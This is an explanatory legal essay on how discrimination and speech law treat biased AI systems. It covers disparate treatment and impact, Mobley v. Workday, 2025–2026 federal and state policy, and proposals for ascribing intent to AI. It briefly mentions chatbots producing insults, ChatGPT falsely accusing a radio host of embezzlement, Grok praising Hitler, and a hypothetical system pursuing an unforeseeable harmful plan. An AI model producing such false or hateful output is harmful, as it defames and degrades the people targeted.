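Suppose an experiment shows that a chatbot's insults come entirely from its training data, because the same algorithm produces none when trained on different text. The developer may have chosen hostile text on purpose, never looked at the text, or checked it carefully and missed something. An intent-based account would judge these cases differently, but the experiment does not show which one occurred. It does show that the relevant decisions were about collecting and checking text rather than, say, about the output rule.

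The source of a bias also does not determine its effects. Two chatbots might produce identical insults, one because of its data and the other because of its output rule, and the people who read them would suffer the same harm. The same chatbot could do little damage in a laboratory and a great deal on a social network with millions of users. A developer who knows the source can choose a better repair, but must look at how people use the system to find out how much harm it does.

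Training data from a hostile source can even be used with good intent and to good effect. Li and co-authors added hostile 4chan posts to a model's training data to make the model easier to detoxify, and they succeeded.

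## How the law applies intent and effect tests to AI systems

American courts decide discrimination cases using two tests, one based on intent and one on effect. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a group without sufficient reason, regardless of intent.

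Both tests mainly govern decisions about people, such as whom to hire, insure or lend to. A chatbot's insult to a group is not such a decision, so other rules apply to it, such as those on threats, harassment and defamation.

### The American tests

The Supreme Court established the effect test in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Employees without diplomas who already held those jobs did them satisfactorily. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Court ruled the requirement unlawful under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination. Congress added the test to Title VII in 1991.

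The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds governments, and violating it requires intent to discriminate. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C., failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that such a gap can be evidence of a discriminatory purpose but is not enough by itself. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) made purpose harder to prove. Massachusetts favoured veterans for government jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. Legislators knew this, but the Court asked whether they had acted at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. This test is stricter than Garcia's account of racism, under which knowing about a harm and not caring can be enough.

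A private employer is also liable for disparate treatment only if it acted intentionally, but it doesn't need to have meant any harm. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a city department made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistic was accurate and nobody was hostile to women, but the Court ruled against the department because it had set the charge by sex. An employer whose hiring model takes sex as an input therefore can't defend it just by showing that sex improves the predictions. The test is much harder to apply when a model infers sex from other inputs without anyone having planned it.

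Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that both tests are hard to apply to machine learning. A model can be biased even if its developer wants to be fair, so there may be no intent to find. A prejudiced employer can also choose skewed data on purpose and pass off the result as an accident, which Barocas and Selbst call masking. They thought disparate impact was the more promising test for most cases, but expected that employers could justify many biased models.

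### What each side has to prove

A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has up to three steps, and evidence about data, labels and algorithm matters differently at each.

| Step | Who must prove it | What they must prove | Useful evidence about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Applicant | A particular practice disadvantages a group | How often the model recommends members of each group |
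| Justification | Employer | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Whether the labels measure good work and the model predicts it |
| Alternative | Applicant | The employer refuses to adopt a practice that meets its needs with less disparity | What happens when someone changes the data, labels or algorithm |

At the first step, applicants normally have to identify the practice that causes the disparity. If they can show that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, they may treat the whole process as one practice. They might therefore be able to challenge a model without knowing whether its data or its algorithm causes the disparity.

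Suppose an employer trains a model on managers' ratings of past employees and uses it to recommend applicants for a sales job. The table compares it with two invented alternatives.

| Version of the model | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio | Agreement with managers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 30% | 18% | 60% | 75% |
| Trained on sales figures instead of ratings | 28% | 24% | 86% | 68% |
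| Trained on ratings with another algorithm | 29% | 25% | 86% | 75% |

Under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 80% generally counted as evidence of a disparate impact, so the model in use would fail that rule of thumb. The employer would then point out that the model predicts managers' ratings. Barocas and Selbst saw this defense as the main weakness of the impact test. Machine learning is designed to find predictive patterns, so a model can seem justified even when it predicts the results of earlier prejudice, such as managers' unfairly low ratings of Black employees.

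At the third step, the applicants could propose either alternative. They would have to prove only that changing the labels or the algorithm would reduce the disparity and still meet the employer's needs, not that either one was *the* source of the disparity. The other algorithm is the safer choice for them because it agrees with the ratings equally well. The employer could object that the version trained on sales figures agrees less with the ratings, but it would be assuming that the ratings are right. Applicants rarely have the data or the model, so they depend on a court to make the company hand them over.

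An employer that tries to remove a disparity can also face a claim of disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who lost their chance of promotion, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. Developers who compare models before using any are in a safer legal position than an employer that changes the results afterwards.

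### Direct discrimination without a hostile motive

The UK's Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or race. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when that rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. EU law makes a similar distinction.

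These categories resemble the American ones, but direct discrimination doesn't require a wish to disadvantage anyone. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim for free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. Although the council wanted to help pensioners, the House of Lords found direct discrimination because the man would have swum for free if he had been a woman. The European Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Dekker* (1990), in which an employer turned down a pregnant applicant because of what her leave would cost.

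A company can justify indirect discrimination but usually can't justify direct discrimination, so the category can decide a case. Lawyers tend to treat algorithmic bias as indirect. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that some of it is direct. A model can discriminate directly by relying on a feature so closely tied to a protected characteristic that using one amounts to using the other, as with pension age and sex. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, for example, marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Most proxies are less closely tied to a protected characteristic. A postcode may indicate a person's race, but people of several races usually share it, so any discrimination that results from using it is more likely to be indirect.

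Adams-Prassl and his co-authors also consider models that reproduce the prejudices of the people whose decisions they learned from. British courts can find direct discrimination even when a person's prejudice is unconscious. If the courts extended that reasoning to models, a disparity copied from prejudiced labels might be direct discrimination, while one that came from having too few examples of a group would probably be indirect.

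### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, a maker of personnel software, for discrimination by race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and says he received no offers. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025), a federal court in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed. Both sets of claims concerned the same software and rejections, but only the intentional-discrimination claims required him to make a plausible case about Workday's intent.

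Workday also argued that it was not the employer. The court let the case continue because Mobley had adequately alleged that Workday acted as an agent of the companies that used its tools, as the law firm Maynard Nexsen explains in *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. A software company can therefore face such a claim even though its customers do the hiring.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed, over Workday's objections, as a nationwide collective action that other applicants aged 40 or over could join. She found that the alleged use of AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" pointed to a unified policy, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. The applicants therefore shared a central question, whether the system disadvantages people over 40, and did not yet have to identify which part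 of it was responsible.

Workday then argued that the federal law on age discrimination lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, HR Dive reported. Judge Lin rejected the argument, and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's page on *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Claims under California law had survived another challenge in June. None of these rulings decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage anyone. If the applicants prove a disparity, evidence about labels and alternative models will become much more important.

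### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped using the disparate-impact test, on which Mobley's case depends. On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), that sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directs agencies to give its enforcement low priority. Trump argues that the test pushes employers to balance their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits.

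*Ricci* gives that worry some basis. But the order also describes the test as creating a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination, which is hard to reconcile with the employer's right to justify a practice. Barocas and Selbst had the opposite concern, that employers could justify a model too easily.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, supported Mobley earlier in his case. In September 2025 it told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025). The Justice Department has since called the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, HR Dive reported.

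A president can't repeal a statute, however, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department therefore effectively ended such claims under its Title VI regulations when it removed the test from them in December 2025, as the law firm NT Lakis explains in *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact, Affirmative Action from Title VI Rules*.

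A second executive order, from July 2025, covers what language models write, but it applies only to models that federal agencies buy (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). One of its two principles requires models to be truthful and historically accurate, which an agency can judge from their outputs. The other, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

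The ban on intentional encoding treats bias differently depending on its source. If a model unintentionally picks up a racial stereotype from web text, the developer has not intentionally encoded anything, but a developer who secretly corrects the stereotype might have. The order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among objectionable practices and cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. A hidden instruction like the one OpenAI added to DALL-E 2 prompts might violate this rule if a company put it in a language model for the government. Disclosing the instruction could solve the problem, since the order allows vendors to comply by revealing their system prompts.

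The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to write these principles into their purchasing policies. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise.

### Colorado, Texas and Connecticut

Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that would have given companies a duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" when they used AI for important decisions. Grok's developer, xAI, sued, alleging that the state was trying to embed its "preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as HR Dive reported. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced the law before it had taken effect.

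The main rules of the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill drops the special duty and relies on the state's existing discrimination laws. Companies that use automated tools for decisions in areas such as employment, lending and housing will have to notify people. After an unfavourable decision, they will have to explain the tool's role and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Developers will have to describe the tool's known limitations and, as far as they know, the kinds of training data they used.

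If a tool leads to unlawful discrimination, a court will divide fault between the developer and the company that used it. Swap experiments could help by showing what each could have changed, but a party's share of the cause can differ from its share of the fault. The developer might have caused most of a disparity through a flaw that nobody could have foreseen, while the company ignored clear warnings about a smaller flaw.

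Under Texas's intent test, a claim of discrimination requires both intent and an adverse outcome, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). Connecticut has instead amended its discrimination law so that employers can't cite an automated tool's involvement as a defence. Its courts may consider an employer's testing for bias as a mitigating factor.

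Colorado's version may still face a federal challenge. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal consumer law may override it, because liability could push developers to alter accurate outputs. Like the dispute over the order on "woke AI", this one is partly about the baseline. The commission treats departures from accuracy as the harm, while under an impact test the effect of an accurate prediction on a group also matters.

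### Insults, threats and false accusations

Colorado's new law excludes content moderation, so it does not help a speaker of African American English whose harmless comments a filter hides. It also excludes general chatbots if nobody intends or markets them for important decisions about people and their terms of use forbid that use. A racial insult from such a chatbot falls under speech law, where liability often depends on what the speaker knew or intended.

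In the United States, the First Amendment protects most hateful opinions. Threats are an exception, but in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that their words would be taken as a threat. Someone who sues for defamation must show that a false statement was about them, so a slur against millions of people usually gives none of them a claim. Public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

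British law uses both intent and effect tests. Under the Public Order Act 1986, a person can commit an offence by using threatening, abusive or insulting words that are likely to stir up racial hatred, even without intending to. The corresponding offence for religious hatred requires both threatening words and intent. The Equality Act defines harassment by its "purpose or effect", so an employer or a business could be liable for degrading conduct that nobody meant to be degrading. A chatbot's racist reply to a customer fits this definition more easily than it would fit one that requires hostility.

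A state of mind is hard to establish when a chatbot makes a false accusation. ChatGPT wrongly stated that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025, finding neither negligence nor actual malice. Nobody at OpenAI had written the accusation or known that ChatGPT would produce it.

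### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) propose a way to stop companies from escaping liability because their software has no intentions. They compare an AI program to an agent that lacks intentions but creates risks while working for someone else. They would hold the people and companies behind the program responsible for those risks under objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do.

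One proposal is to apply to AI programs two methods that courts already use for people and corporations. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it can test for reasonable care instead of a state of mind. Where a human speaker would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly, the company behind an AI program would be liable if it had not taken reasonable care in designing, maintaining or using it.

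For defamation, Ayres and Balkin would therefore treat a language model as a possibly defective product rather than a careless journalist. Reasonable care would include choosing suitable material for pretraining and fine-tuning, filtering harmful outputs, testing the model and updating it when new problems appear. Experiments that locate the source of a toxic output would be useful evidence because they can show which precaution would have prevented it. A person who uses a model to produce a false accusation and then publishes it would also remain responsible.

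Ayres and Balkin argue that courts consider a human speaker's state of mind mainly to protect liberty, because people who fear a lawsuit may censor themselves. A program has no liberty to protect and feels no fear, but the threat of liability can deter its developer, who might respond by filtering too much. Filters already tend to remove harmless text in African American English, so a standard of reasonable care would have to count wrongful blocking as a harm too.

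Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that people who emphasize AI's lack of intentions underestimate how far legal intent already is from a private state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who signed a contract to sell his farm claimed that he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts should ask when it makes sense to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and then attribute that conduct to the people or companies responsible for it.

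Ayres and Balkin also want courts to ascribe intentions, and they cite some of the same areas of law, which weakens the objection. The two proposals could still lead to different results when a system pursues a harmful plan that its makers could not reasonably have foreseen. Ayres and Balkin's standard of care would often excuse the company, while Gervais and Nay's approach could let a court treat the plan as intentional and hold the company responsible. Neither proposal changes which kinds of speech are unlawful. Grok's praise of Hitler would have been protected opinion in the United States if a person had posted it, so replacing the test of intent would not by itself give anyone grounds to sue xAI over it.
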